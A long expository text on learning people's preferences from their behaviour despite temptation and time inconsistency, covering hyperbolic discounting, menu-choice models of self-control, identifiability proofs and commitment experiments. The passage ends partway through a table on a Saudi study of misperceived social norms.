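A doctor who makes the same mistake every hour is hard to distinguish from one who has a good reason, and people make similar mistakes in their own lives. Consider someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. An observer who assumes softmax choice can predict that this person will smoke tomorrow, but will conclude that they value smoking, because softmax allows only random errors. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) uses the smoker to argue for building systematic errors into the model of the demonstrator.

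They model temptation as a kind of impatience called hyperbolic discounting. An ordinary discount factor γ shrinks a reward by the same proportion for every step of delay. Hyperbolic discounting instead multiplies a reward d steps away by 1/(1+kd), where k sets how steep the discounting is. With k equal to 1, delaying an immediate reward by one step halves its value, but delaying a reward from 30 steps away to 31 lowers its discounted value by only 3%. Someone who discounts days in this way takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. On day 30, they switch to the $100.

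### Alice and Beth go to lunch

The demonstrators in Evans and colleagues' work walk around a small grid of streets looking for somewhere to eat. The grid has a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop, one near the starting point and one beside the shortest route to the cafe. One demonstrator, Alice, sets off along that route but stops at the doughnut shop beside it. Her walk is inefficient whatever she wants, because the first branch was closer if she wanted a doughnut, and she should have kept going if she wanted the cafe.

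Hyperbolic discounting can explain it. Each place gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, which lets the model represent food that is pleasant now and regrettable afterwards. Suppose the doughnut gives 10 on arrival and −10 one step later, while the cafe gives −10 and then 20. Let k be 1. When the doughnut is 5 steps away and the cafe 7, their discounted values are

doughnut: 10/6 − 10/7 = 0.24

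cafe: −10/8 + 20/9 = 0.97

so Alice heads for the cafe. The order changes as she walks.

| Steps to the doughnut | Steps to the cafe | Value of the doughnut | Value of the cafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.83 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.67 | 1.50 |
| No discounting | No discounting | 0 | 10 |

She turns in for the doughnut when she is one step from the door. An ordinary discount factor could not produce this reversal, because walking closer would multiply both values by the same amount and keep their order the same. An observer who knows the noise level but ignores the discounting would infer from many such choices at the door that the doughnut is worth 0.17 more than the cafe, although the cafe is worth 10 more without discounting.

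The discount function does not settle how somebody plans, because a plan depends on what the person expects to do later. Evans and colleagues write the value of taking action a in state s, after a delay of d steps, as

EU(s,a,d) = r(s,a)/(1+kd) + E[EU(s',a',d+1)]

where E averages over the next state s' and the next action a'. A naive agent predicts a' using the delay d+1, as though she will go on weighing rewards from today's distance. A sophisticated agent predicts a' using a delay of 0, which is how she really will choose when she gets there. Alice is naive. She expects to walk past the doughnut shop, and is wrong.

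Beth has similar preferences but is sophisticated. She foresees that the short route ends in a doughnut, worth 0.24 to her at the start, so she takes a longer route. If the detour puts the cafe 9 steps away, the cafe is still worth −10/10 + 20/11 = 0.82. If there is no detour, Beth goes straight to the nearer doughnut shop, unless the cafe is good enough that she can trust herself to resist the doughnut. A standard observer would see only a needlessly long walk and might assign reward to places along it, as with the woman who didn't know about the shortcut.

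### Inferring preferences and weaknesses together

The observer doesn't know in advance whether a person is naive, is sophisticated or doesn't discount at all, so Evans and colleagues infer this together with the person's reward function, beliefs about which places are open, value of k and noise level. The prior is uniform over a bounded range for each quantity. A computer then scores each combination in a grid of possible values by how probable it makes the recorded walk.

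This produces a joint distribution, which shows what has to be true together. For Alice's walk, either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, she must prefer the cafe enough to set out for it but not enough to resist the doughnut. The range of preferences that fits can be quite narrow. In the example above, comparing only those two places and leaving out noise, the cafe's later reward has to lie between about 13.4 and 20.8 to produce this behaviour.

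If the noodle shop is closed, Beth's walk has another possible explanation. She may have wanted noodles, not known the shop was closed, and settled for the cafe when she found the door locked. In the posterior, a strong liking for noodles best explains the walk if she believed the shop was open, but if she knew it was closed, the walk gives no information about how much she likes noodles.

Several walks by the same person leave fewer plausible explanations for their choices. Evans and colleagues gave their model three lunches, in which the demonstrator ate doughnuts twice and went to the cafe once, by Beth's long route. The model assigned a probability of 0.59 to a preference for the cafe, even though the demonstrator chose doughnuts more often. A model without time inconsistency infers a preference for doughnuts and treats the lunch at the cafe as noise. The detour is the deciding evidence,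 because someone who simply liked doughnuts better would have no reason to avoid the shop.

Still, a probability of 0.59 is only modest support. It rises as the observer's prior gives less weight to very noisy demonstrators.

### What human judges made of the same walks

Alice and Beth are invented, so nobody can check the inferences against their real values. Evans and colleagues used human judges instead, assuming that people are good at inferring each other's preferences in simple, familiar situations.

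In the first experiment, 120 people saw Alice's or Beth's walk after two earlier lunches that suggested she liked the cafe. They rated several explanations from 1 to 3. On average, they rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding temptation highest for Beth, above a wish for variety, a taste for long walks or a preference for doughnuts. Since the earlier lunches had already suggested a preference for the cafe, the experiment tested how people explain a lapse more than whether they can discover the preference behind it.

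The second experiment removed those hints. The judges weren't shown any earlier lunches or told that the walker knew which shops were open, and they wrote 31 explanations for Alice and 40 for Beth in their own words. Temptation was a much less popular explanation this time. False beliefs and ordinary preferences were more common, for example that Alice hadn't realised the nearer doughnut shop was open, or that she liked the second branch better. The model also ranked temptation below these, because temptation fits only a narrow range of rewards, and the model and the judges agreed on the three leading explanations for each walk.

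In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three lunches and said which place the walker preferred. The cafe got 54%, close to the model's 0.59. Evans and colleagues call this a majority and give a margin of 7 percentage points, but that range includes an even split. The usual 95% margin for 50 independent yes-or-no answers would be wider, at about 14 points. The result counts against the idea that people simply equate the most frequent choice with the preferred one, but it is too weak to show that most people infer a preference for the cafe.

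Even perfect agreement with human judges would not show that either the judges or the model were right. People may share a tendency to infer temptation too readily when somebody eats a doughnut, and a model that matched them would make the same mistake. Evans and colleagues list finding another standard as a priority for later work.

### When the inferred reward leads to harm

Hyperbolic discounting describes how Alice's ranking changes, but doesn't establish which ranking expresses her values. Evans and colleagues look for the undiscounted rewards. Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, instead gives the person two reward functions, one for System 1 (fast, automatic reactions) and one for System 2 (slow deliberation). The person maximises System 2's reward minus a control cost, which is ψ times the System 1 reward they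 give up.

His example is a dieter choosing between a doughnut and a kale smoothie. System 1 scores them 1 and 0, and System 2 scores them −1 and 1. If the dieter eats at once, the doughnut is worth −1 overall and the kale is worth 1 − ψ, so the dieter chooses kale only if ψ is at most 2. If the snack is for tomorrow, System 1 discounts its scores by γ₁ and System 2 by γ₂. This raises the limit to 2γ₂/γ₁, because System 1 discounts more steeply. With γ₁ = 0.6 and γ₂ = 0.99, the limit is 3.3, so a dieter with ψ = 3 eats the doughnut today but would choose kale for tomorrow.

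Peysakhovich put simulated dieters with ψ = 5 on a grid containing one doughnut and one kale smoothie. Dieters that started in the corner took a route around the doughnut to reach the smoothie, while those that started close to the doughnut ate it. He then gave several inference methods 50 walks from every possible starting square, along with the correct discount factors, so that any failure could not be due to too little data or a wrong guess about patience.

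Standard inverse reinforcement learning inferred that the dieters liked doughnuts, because no other single reward function explains why they ate them at close range. An assistant relying on this result would bring a dieter a doughnut rather than nothing. That outcome scores −1 under System 2's reward, so the help leaves the dieter worse off. Methods based on the correct two-system model, however, found that only System 1's reward favoured the doughnut.

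The two-system method did not always work. Peysakhovich simulated two kinds of dieter. For one, the control cost is calculated as if System 1 will get its way from the next step onwards. For the other, it takes into account the dieter's actual future behaviour. A method built for the first kind went wrong in the same way as the standard method when applied to the second, but a method built for the second kind still gave the right order of preferences when applied to the first. A small error about how somebody anticipates temptation can therefore bring back the standard method's mistake.

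The judgement of harm also assumes that System 2's reward is the person's true utility. Peysakhovich says that his model gives a clear measure of welfare if this holds. A dieter who, on reflection, thinks an occasional doughnut is worth having would disagree with this measure, and the walks could not show which is right.

### Known impatience is not enough

Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, prove that even an observer who knows exactly how a person discounts and whether she is naive cannot generally work out what she would do if she were patient.

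They illustrate time inconsistency with a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising −16, and enjoying the benefits afterwards 30, while going home is worth 0. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so joining looks worthwhile. Once the person is in the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better. A naive person joins and then goes home. A sophisticated one foresees this and never joins. Skalse and Abate add a resolute person, who joins and exercises because she sticks to the ranking she had at the start. Exponential discounting is the only kind under which all three always behave alike.

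Their main results concern softmax versions of these people. For naive and sophisticated demonstrators, unlimited data determine the reward function up to an adapted form of the potential-based shaping that made the woman's walks through the park ambiguous. Adding the same amount to the value of every action in a state doesn't change behaviour, and some reward function always produces the shifted values. With ordinary discounting, this shaping does no damage while the environment stays the same, but it can do damage when the observer wants to remove the demonstrator's impatience.

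The gym shows why. Consider a second woman who loves joining things and hates being in gyms.

| | First woman | Second woman |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for joining | −1 | 14 |
| Reward for exercising | −16 | −46 |
| Reward for going home from the gym | 0 | −30 |
| Reward for the later benefits | 30 | 30 |
| Joining and exercising, valued at the start | 1 | 1 |
| Joining and going home, valued at the start | −1 | −1 |
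| Advantage of exercising over going home, valued in the gym | −1 | −1 |
| Joining and exercising, without discounting | 13 | −2 |

If both women are naive or both are sophisticated, they choose each action with the same softmax probability. The second woman gets an extra 15 for joining and loses an extra 30 one step later, and these cancel exactly because k = 1 halves the later amount. Without discounting, the extra loss is larger than the extra gain, so a patient version of the second woman would stay at home, while a patient version of the first would join and exercise. An assistant that wanted to help each woman overcome her impatience should therefore encourage the first to go to the gym and leave the second alone, but it cannot tell from their behaviour which woman is which.

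Skalse and Abate prove that this happens for every reward function in nearly every environment where all episodes end within a fixed number of steps. The exception is when the demonstrator weighs the next step against the present just as the patient comparison does. Their theorem covers one environment at a time, so a new choice can help tell the two women apart. If both are naive and somebody offers them a free guest pass, the first expects to gain 2 from using it and the second expects to lose at least 13, so their answers would differ. The observer has to arrange such an offer or happen to find one in the record.

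### Measuring the impatience

In practice the observer also has to estimate the discounting. Economists usually replace the hyperbola with a simpler formula, quasi-hyperbolic discounting, in which rewards now, one period away and two periods away have weights of 1, βδ and βδ². The factor δ represents ordinary patience. When β is below 1, it reduces the weight of every reward that isn't immediate. Economists call this present bias, and it corresponds to temptation.

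Choices alone do not determine β and δ. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove that for sophisticated demonstrators, any β and δ can explain any set of choice probabilities with suitable rewards. This holds even if the observer fixes the reward of one action at zero, as is usual. For example, if a woman attends half of her breast-screening appointments, softmax choice implies that the discomfort of a scan equals its discounted later benefit. If the benefit is 10, the discomfort could be 5 with βδ = 0.5, or 9 with βδ = 0.9. Without discounting, the benefit exceeds the discomfort by 5 in the first case and by only 1 in the second.

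*Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (Fang and Wang, 2015) studied decisions about mammograms and proposed using variables that affect beliefs about the future but not the present reward. A family history of cancer might be one. Suppose it raises the expected benefit of the scan from 10 to 14 without changing the discomfort. With σ = 1, attendance rises to 88% if βδ is 0.5 and to 97% if βδ is 0.9, so comparing women with and without the history shows how heavily they discount the future. The comparison fails if a family history also makes the scan itself more frightening. The working-paper version (Fang and Wang, 2010) reported evidence of both present bias and naivety.

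Fang and Wang's proof does not show that their method works. They claimed that it identifies the rewards and discounting for almost all datasets. Abbring and Daljord (2019), in *A Comment on "Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting"*, pointed out that the model has more equations than unknowns, so a dataset picked at random almost never fits it. The claim can therefore be true even if the method fails on every dataset that the model could have produced, and only those datasets matter. For example, suppose that in some model three measurements all equal the sum of two unknown numbers. Three random measurements almost never agree, so the model passes Fang and Wang's test. But when the measurements do agree, they reveal only the sum, not the two numbers.

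A weaker version of the idea still holds. The sketch with the family history assumed that the observer knows the future benefits. A real observer must work them out from the same choices, and the resulting equations can have several solutions. Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, found that for people without present bias, one restriction of this kind narrows the discount factor to a finite set of values, possibly more than one. For sophisticated people with present bias, Abbring and colleagues show that two restrictions generally leave a finite number of pairs of β and δ. They think Fang and Wang's model may be identified after all.

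β and δ also enter the equations almost interchangeably, so a finite sample gives a good estimate of their product but poor estimates of each. An observer trying to infer someone's values needs β to separate temptation from ordinary patience. Abbring and colleagues conclude that researchers should look directly for preference reversals, the distinguishing sign of present bias. In Richard Thaler's classic example, people who prefer one apple today to two tomorrow tend to prefer two apples in a year and a day to one in a year.

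### Reversals without temptation

Reversing an earlier choice seems to be the clearest behavioural sign of temptation. In 1998, Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked people to choose a snack for the following week, and about half chose a healthy one. A week later they unexpectedly let people change their minds, and only about 20% chose the healthy snack. Researchers often cite this as a textbook case of time inconsistency.

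Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, show that consistent people could have produced the same figures. Suppose that on the day, each person has an 80% chance of feeling normal and liking the unhealthy snack better by 1 unit, and a 20% chance of feeling overfull and liking the healthy one better by 5 units. Someone who doesn't yet know how she will feel chooses the healthy snack, because she expects the unhealthy one to be worse by 0.2 units (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2). If 38% of people are in this position and the rest already know how they will feel, then 50% choose the healthy snack in advance and 20% choose it on the day. About 30% switch to the unhealthy snack, and nobody switches the other way.

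If temptation caused the switch, the choice made a week earlier is the better guide to what the person would endorse, but if she has found out how hungry she is, the later choice is better because she made it with more information. Alice, too, may have turned towards the doughnut shop because she realised halfway that she was hungrier than she had thought. Evans and colleagues' model does not include this explanation.

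Strack and Taubinsky prove that the problem is general. Their theorem covers options that lie along a line, such as amounts of work to do today, where a person has one favourite and likes other options less the further they are from it. If the observer knows the person's full ranking in advance, the observer can rule out that she is consistent and has correct expectations only if she always reverses her ranking of some pair of options later, not just if she usually does. Strack and Taubinsky know of no experiment of this type that has found a reversal every time.

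Estimates of β are also affected by assumptions about what people learn between planning a task and doing it. In an example based on real experiments, people plan to split a task equally between two days, but when the first day arrives they do only 45% of the work on average, with some variation. Under the usual assumptions, the estimate of β is 0.82 or 0.67, depending on how fast effort becomes unpleasant. Other assumptions fit the same data exactly and give values from 0.15 to 8.17. A β above 1 would mean that people put too much weight on the future.

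People's behaviour does not support the assumption that only the delay changes between the two choices, which would let an observer avoid this problem. If switching came from a stable weakness, the same people should switch each time. But in a food experiment by Sally Sadoff and colleagues, the correlation in switching between two occasions was only 0.2 to 0.33, so stable differences between people would explain 4% to 11% of the variation. Strack and Taubinsky also find that adding data on who signs up to restrict their own later choices does not remove the ambiguity.

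Time inconsistency is easier to detect when preferences are measured in something whose value doesn't change with appetite, such as money payable much later. Suppose people state how much of this money they would give up to get their preferred snack. In advance, someone would pay $1 to have the healthy snack instead of the unhealthy one. On the day, she would pay $1 for the unhealthy snack 80% of the time and $5 for the healthy one 20% of the time, so on average the healthy snack is worth 0.2 × $5 − 0.8 × $1 = $0.20 more to her. A consistent person with correct expectations would give the same average at both times, because surprises about hunger cancel out. The drop from $1 to $0.20 is therefore evidence of time inconsistency, whatever she learned in between. The calculation assumes that hunger doesn't change how much she values later money, and that each dollar matters equally over such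 small sums. Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin met similar conditions in 2019 by asking people, both in advance and on the day, how much work they would do for various payments. A record of somebody's lunches doesn't show how much they would have paid to get each one.

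## The dieter's menu: what choices made in advance reveal

A record of lunches shows only what people ate, but people also choose in advance what they will be able to eat. A dieter might book a table at a restaurant without desserts, which someone happy to eat cake would have no reason to do. Such choices are evidence of a commitment preference, which is how a person ranks options when choosing before temptation acts. *Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001) models choice in two stages and shows how to use this evidence.

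### Two stages and two utilities

In the morning the person picks a menu, the set of items that will be available at lunch. At lunch she picks one item from it. Each item x has a commitment utility c(x), which is its worth to her if it is the only item on the menu, and a temptation utility t(x), which measures how strongly it attracts her at lunchtime. At lunch she takes the item with the highest

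u(x) = c(x) + t(x)

In the morning, knowing this, she values a menu M at

U(M) = max [c(x) + t(x)] − max t(x)

where each maximum runs over the items on the menu. If she eats x while y is the most tempting item available, the menu is worth c(x) minus t(y) − t(x), and this difference is the cost of self-control. On a menu with a single item the temptation terms cancel and leave c(x).

Suppose that for a dieter called Carol, salad has c = 5 and t = 0, and cake has c = 1 and t = 3. Salad has the higher u, 5 against 4, so she eats salad even when there is cake. But a menu with both items is worth only 5 − 3 = 2 to her, while a menu with salad alone is worth 5. She would give something up to have the cake removed, although she never eats it, unlike Beth, who took the long way round the doughnut shop only because she expected to give in. Someone who observed only Carol's lunches would correctly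 infer that she chooses salad over cake, but would miss that removing the cake is worth 3 units to her.

Carol ranks combinations of a menu and an item eaten from it, and her ranking stays the same all day, whereas Alice's changed as she walked. Gul and Pesendorfer can therefore say that Carol is better off without the cake. However, they point out that a person who always gives in behaves the same way in their model as in older models where preferences change over time. Only their model implies a clear conclusion about such a person's welfare, so that conclusion comes from the choice of model and not from her behaviour.

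Gul and Pesendorfer prove that some c and t in the formula for U reproduce a person's ranking of menus if and only if the ranking meets four conditions. Three are standard in economics: the ranking is complete and consistent, it has no sudden jumps, and mixing each of two menus with the same chance of a third does not change their order. The fourth, set betweenness, requires that if menu M is at least as good as menu N, a menu that combines them is no better than M and no worse than N. Carol's ranking satisfies set betweenness, since she values salad alone at 5, both items at 2 and cake alone at 1.

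Their proof needs menus that contain lotteries, which also let an observer measure how strong a temptation is. If Carol commits to a 25% chance of salad and a 75% chance of cake, the commitment is worth 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 1 = 2, the same as a menu with both items. If a person has some self-control, neither c nor t is constant, and neither is a rescaled version of the other, then her complete ranking of menus determines c and t, apart from a common unit of measurement and a constant added to each. The remaining ambiguity is harmless, like the choice between dollars and cents, and is much smaller than the ambiguity left by behaviour in one environment.

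### Why no record of meals is enough

Milli (2022), in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, asked what a machine could learn about such a person. Her example is a dieter who hides Oreos at the back of a cabinet and occasionally eats them. A robot that took the lapses as evidence of what the dieter wants might move the Oreos to the kitchen table. Milli proved that, with a finite list of items and no lotteries, the robot cannot avoid this kind of mistake by watching more meals, because any record of items chosen from menus fits some person with exactly the opposite commitment preference equally well.

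The proof constructs that person. Number the items from 1 to n, with 1 the best and n the worst according to the real person's c. Give the other person these utilities:

c'(i) = i

t'(i) = c(i) + t(i) − i

The sum c' + t' equals c + t for every item, so both people have the same u and choose the same item from every menu. But c' is highest for the item that the real person ranks last, and so on down the list, so the two commitment rankings are exact opposites. (The dissertation prints c'(i) = −i, apparently a slip, since that choice would keep the original order.)

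Applied to salad and cake, the construction turns person A, who would rather commit to salad, into person B, who would rather commit to cake.

| | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment utility c of salad and cake | 3, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Temptation utility t of salad and cake | 0, 3 | 2, 2 |
| Sum u of salad and cake | 3, 4 | 3, 4 |
| Item eaten when both are available | Cake | Cake |
| Worth of a menu with salad only | 3 | 1 |
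| Worth of a menu with cake only | 1 | 2 |
| Worth of a menu with both | 1 | 2 |

A and B both eat the cake, but A wishes it had not been there and B is glad of it. Even if they chose by softmax, the observer could not tell them apart, because their choice probabilities would depend only on u. A guest pass could separate the two women at the gym, but new menus would not separate A from B, because they choose the same item from every possible menu.

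An observer who ignores temptation would assume that a menu's value is the highest u of any item on it. Milli proves that this assumption ranks menus correctly only if all items are equally tempting or c is a rescaled version of t. She also simulated people with random utilities for ten items. As she moved c and t further apart, the observer ranked a growing share of pairs of menus in the wrong order.

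The theorem depends on the cost of self-control being a simple difference in temptation. In *Uphill Self-Control*, Noor and Takeoka (2009) let the cost rise more steeply with each further unit of resistance. Suppose the cost is the square of the difference, and the options are salad (c = 4, t = 0), a muffin (c = 2.5, t = 1) and cake (c = 0, t = 2). When only salad and the muffin are available, salad is worth 4 − 1 = 3 and the muffin 2.5, so a person eats salad. When cake is added, salad is worth 4 − 4 = 0, the muffin 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 and cake 0, so she eats the muffin. In Gul and Pesendorfer's version, adding an item that she doesn't eat never changes what she does eat. An observer who saw such a switch would have some evidence of temptation from meals alone, although cake might also change her choice in other ways, for example by making the muffin seem a moderate choice.

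### What comparisons between menus add

We can tell person A from person B by asking whether they would rather have a menu with only salad or one with both items. Only A prefers the salad-only menu. Milli's method for learning a person's preferences consists of such questions. For each pair of items, the person compares the menu that contains both with each of the two menus that contain only one. Her answers show which item she would eat and which one tempts her more.

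| How she ranks the menus | Item she would eat | More tempting item |
|---|---|---|
| Salad only, then both, then cake only | Salad | Cake |
| Cake only, then both, then salad only | Cake | Salad |
| Both equal to salad only | Salad | Salad |
| Both equal to cake only | Cake | Cake |

Carol's answers match the top row, and A's match the bottom row. The method assumes that no two items tie, so it does not strictly cover B, who finds salad and cake equally tempting. It would cover her if the cake's values changed slightly, to c = 1.9 and t = 2.1. She would behave as before and also match the bottom row. A and B would then differ in how they rank the two one-item menus.

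Ten items make 1,023 possible menus, and ranking them with a standard sorting method might take about 9,200 questions, each comparing two menus. Milli's shortcut works because the formula for U depends on only two items, the one the person would eat and the one that tempts her most. Every menu is therefore worth exactly as much as some menu of one or two items. There are n one-item menus and n(n − 1)/2 two-item menus, so n items yield at most n(n + 1)/2 different levels of worth, or 55 for ten items.

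The learner first sorts the items by u and by t, using the questions in the table. This takes on the order of n log n comparisons. The learner then knows which menus are equally good and can sort the groups of equally good menus. There may be about n²/2 groups, and the logarithm of n² is twice that of n, so this second sort takes on the order of n² log n comparisons. For ten items that is at most about 270, and it can be far fewer, because some people's menus form only n groups.

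If a few mistakes are tolerable, n log n comparisons are enough. The first step identifies which item determines each half of the formula for every menu. The worth of a menu is then one of n unknown values of u minus one of n unknown values of t, and each comparison between menus shows which of two such differences is larger. A standard algorithm for fitting a linear rule can find 2n numbers that agree with a random sample of comparisons, and the sample needs to grow only in proportion to n. Both figures are upper limits for these algorithms, and Milli does not rule out an algorithm that needs fewer comparisons.

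"Approximately" means that the learner gets most pairs of menus right, counting all menus equally. That is an odd standard for learning what a dieter values, because most of the 1,023 menus are long, and a random pair consists of two one-item menus only about once in 11,600 draws. The guarantee alone would allow a ranking that got all of those pairs wrong. But a learner who wants only the commitment preference can get it directly, because a one-item menu is worth c. The learner can sort ten items with at most 25 questions, each asking which of two items the dieter would rather be committed to. The rest of the procedure is for finding out what tempts her and how hard it is for her to resist.

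All of this assumes that set betweenness holds. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009), in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, argue that it rules out plausible forms of temptation, including some that may matter in applications. For example, temptations may accumulate, a possibility that Gul and Pesendorfer raise and set aside. Suppose a man values salad at 5, and loses 1 by resisting cake, 1 by resisting crisps and 2 by resisting both. A menu of salad and cake is worth 4 to him, and so is a menu of salad and crisps, but a menu of all three is worth 3. Set betweenness would require 4. His menus do not fall into 55 groups, so the shortcut fails, but his ranking of one-item menus is as informative as before.

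### People who prefer not to face a choice

The model predicts that some people will avoid a temptation they expect to resist, as Carol does. Ordinary data rarely show this, because people who ask for a restriction usually get it, and nobody sees what they would have done without it. *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices* (Toussaert, 2018) describes a laboratory experiment designed to avoid this problem. Participants were paid to do a tedious task that required attention. The temptation was to give up some of the money to read a sensational personal story from somebody else in the room.

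Before the task, participants ranked having no access to the story, having a choice, and getting the story for certain. A random mechanism then determined how far each person's ranking took effect, so some who wanted no access had to face the choice anyway. Between 23% and 36% of participants, depending on how strictly one classifies them, ranked no access first, the choice second and the story last. Only 2.5% ranked no access first and the choice no higher than the story, as standard models of time inconsistency predict for somebody who wants to commit.

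Carol's ranking of the menus does not by itself prove that resisting cake takes effort. She values the salad-only menu at 5, the cake-only menu at 1 and the menu with both at 2. Someone who gives in at random three quarters of the time, and chooses salad effortlessly otherwise, would also value the menu with both at 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 1 = 2. Eddie Dekel and Barton Lipman proved in 2012 that random lapses can always produce the same menu ranking as effortful self-control. To tell the two apart, an observer also needs to see what people eat, since Carol never eats the cake.

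Toussaert therefore also asked people what they expected to do and recorded what they did. Virtually all those with Carol's ranking expected to resist, and only one of those who faced the choice read the story, compared with more than 20% of the other participants. This fits costly self-control much better than random lapses. People with no interest in the story would behave the same way, but they should have been indifferent between having no access and having a choice. Those with Carol's ranking strictly preferred having no access, and that preference is most of the evidence that they were tempted. Participants who faced the choice did somewhat worse at the task, which suggests that resisting took effort, but that result is for the whole sample, not just those with Carol's ranking.

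In a separate study of people in a weight-loss challenge, Toussaert found strong demand for lunch vouchers that excluded unhealthy food. These vouchers are a real-life version of the dieter's menu, but Toussaert did not observe what people ate.

### Keeping options open

A preference for a longer menu is harder to interpret than a preference for a shorter one. The snacker whose appetite changes from day to day likes the unhealthy snack better on 80% of days, by 1 unit, but on average it is worth 0.2 units less to her than the healthy one. If the healthy snack alone counts as 0, a menu with both snacks is worth 0.8, because she takes the unhealthy snack only on the days when she likes it better. She therefore ranks the full menu above either snack alone, which violates set betweenness even though she faces no temptation.

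Suppose having both snacks in front of her also tempts her, which makes her worse off by 0.5 units a day. The full menu is then worth 0.3, so she still refuses a restriction. If temptation makes her worse off by 1 unit instead, the full menu is worth −0.2 and she accepts one. Her choice of menu shows only whether the temptation outweighs the benefit of having both snacks available, so an observer can't conclude from her refusal that nothing tempts her.

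This may partly explain why commitment is less common than simple theories of temptation suggest, a puzzle that *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?* (Laibson, 2015) takes up. The paper counts only "pure" restrictions, those without outside benefits such as a tax advantage. Somebody who locks money in a pension may be afraid of spending it or may just want the tax relief, and an observer whose data leave out the tax rules will mistake one motive for the other.

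### Contracts for more exercise, and for less

Researchers have used commitments to help people eat better, save more, procrastinate less and smoke less. An observer who wants to learn values from such commitments needs the people who commit to be the ones who want protection from temptation, and success on average doesn't establish that. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2021), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, tested this with 1,248 people in an experiment on gym attendance. They offered contracts in which people restricted their own choices or accepted penalties, with no financial gain in return. They separately measured how time-inconsistent each person was and how time-inconsistent people thought they were.

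Carrera and colleagues offered people contracts that committed them to go to the gym more. Many accepted, and attendance rose significantly. But the researchers also offered contracts to go less, and about half of the people who took a contract for more visits also took one for fewer. It is hard to explain both choices by a stable preference. Taking a contract also had little association with either measure of time inconsistency.

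Noisy choice can produce this result, because softmax applies to choices made in advance as well as to the choice of lunch. Suppose a contract is worth −0.5 to someone with no self-control problem, since it can only cost her money, and +1 to someone who needs it. With σ equal to 1, the first person accepts 38% of the time and the second 73% of the time, so a single acceptance multiplies the odds that a person needs the contract by only about 1.9. Milli's algorithms assume that people answer every comparison without error, so using them on real people would require repeating the comparisons and allowing for mistakes.

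Mistaken beliefs about oneself are harder to correct, because people give the same wrong answer when asked again. When Carrera and colleagues gave people information that made them more aware of their time inconsistency, demand for the contracts fell. If people had been committing because they understood their weakness, understanding it better should not have reduced demand. A likely explanation is that some had overestimated how well the contract would work, then realised that they would probably miss their visits and pay the penalty as well.

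The field experiment in *When Commitment Fails* found many people in that position. People with low incomes could open a savings account and choose both their instalment plan and the penalty for breaking it. Savings rose substantially on average, but 55% of the clients defaulted and lost money. The penalties may have been too small. Someone who expects a temptation worth 5 units will think a penalty of 6 is enough. If the temptation turns out to be worth 10, she spends the money and pays the penalty as well.

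Carrera and colleagues estimate that their contracts made people worse off overall, and that a simple subsidy for each visit would have achieved the same change in behaviour more efficiently. The estimate relies on a model of quasi-hyperbolic discounting, in which resisting temptation doesn't itself make people worse off. It therefore leaves out any relief that somebody like Carol might get from a restriction, although a penalty for missing the gym leaves the temptation to stay at home in place.

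Overconfidence makes some advance choices more misleading than others. Suppose person A wrongly believes that she can ignore the cake. She then values the menu with both items at 3, the same as salad alone, and an observer using Milli's method would conclude that she will eat salad and that salad tempts her more. Both conclusions are wrong, though watching what she eats would reveal the first error. Her ranking of the one-item menus still correctly shows which item she would rather be committed to, because it doesn't depend on predicting her own behaviour.

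The answer to that question can also depend on who is listening. Suppose somebody asks B in front of her doctor, and her wish to make a good impression adds 2 to the value of committing to salad. Salad alone is now worth 3 and cake alone 2, so she asks for salad, as A does. Offering the opposite contract, as Carrera and colleagues did, identifies people who agree to anything to please a researcher. It would miss B, because she would turn down a contract to eat more cake.

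## Saudi husbands and women's work: behaviour under a social norm

People respond to what they think their neighbours believe, and they can be wrong about it. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, studied this among young married men in Saudi Arabia, where husbands commonly have the final word on whether their wives take a job. In a national survey of about 1,500 such men in early 2018, 4% had a wife who was working outside the home. An observer who treated this as the husbands' softmax choice, with σ equal to 1, would infer a reward of ln(0.04/0.96) ≈ −3.2 for a wife's outside job. Yet 82% of the men agreed that women "should be allowed to work outside of the home".

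The two figures could have explanations other than a norm. A man may support women's right to work but not want his own wife to use it, and she may not want a job outside the home or be able to find one. To isolate the norm's effect, the researchers ran an experiment that changed men's beliefs about other men's views.

### Correcting a belief about the neighbours

In October 2017, 500 married men aged 18 to 35 came to a hotel in Riyadh in groups of 30. Each group came from one part of the city, and the average man knew 15 of the 29 others. In an anonymous survey on their phones, the men said whether they agreed with the statement about women's work and guessed how many of the others in their group agreed. The closest guess won a prize. Overall, 87% of the men agreed, but the average guess was 63%, and 72% of the men guessed too low for their own group.

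Bursztyn and colleagues call this pluralistic ignorance, meaning that most people privately hold an opinion but believe that most others hold the opposite one. The label is a little strong for these groups, since the average man expected a majority to agree. It fits the neighbourhood as a whole better, because months later, men who had received no correction guessed that only 44% of their neighbours would agree.

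The researchers then showed a random half of the men the true share in their group. Afterwards, every man chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches women with jobs. Three to five months later the researchers phoned the men again and matched 381 of them to their earlier answers.

| Outcome | Men who saw no figures | Men who saw the true share |
|---|---|---|
| Signed his wife up for the job service | 23.5% | 32.0% |
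| Wife had applied for a job outside the home | 5.8% | 16.2% |
| Wife had interviewed for one | 1.1% | 5.8% |
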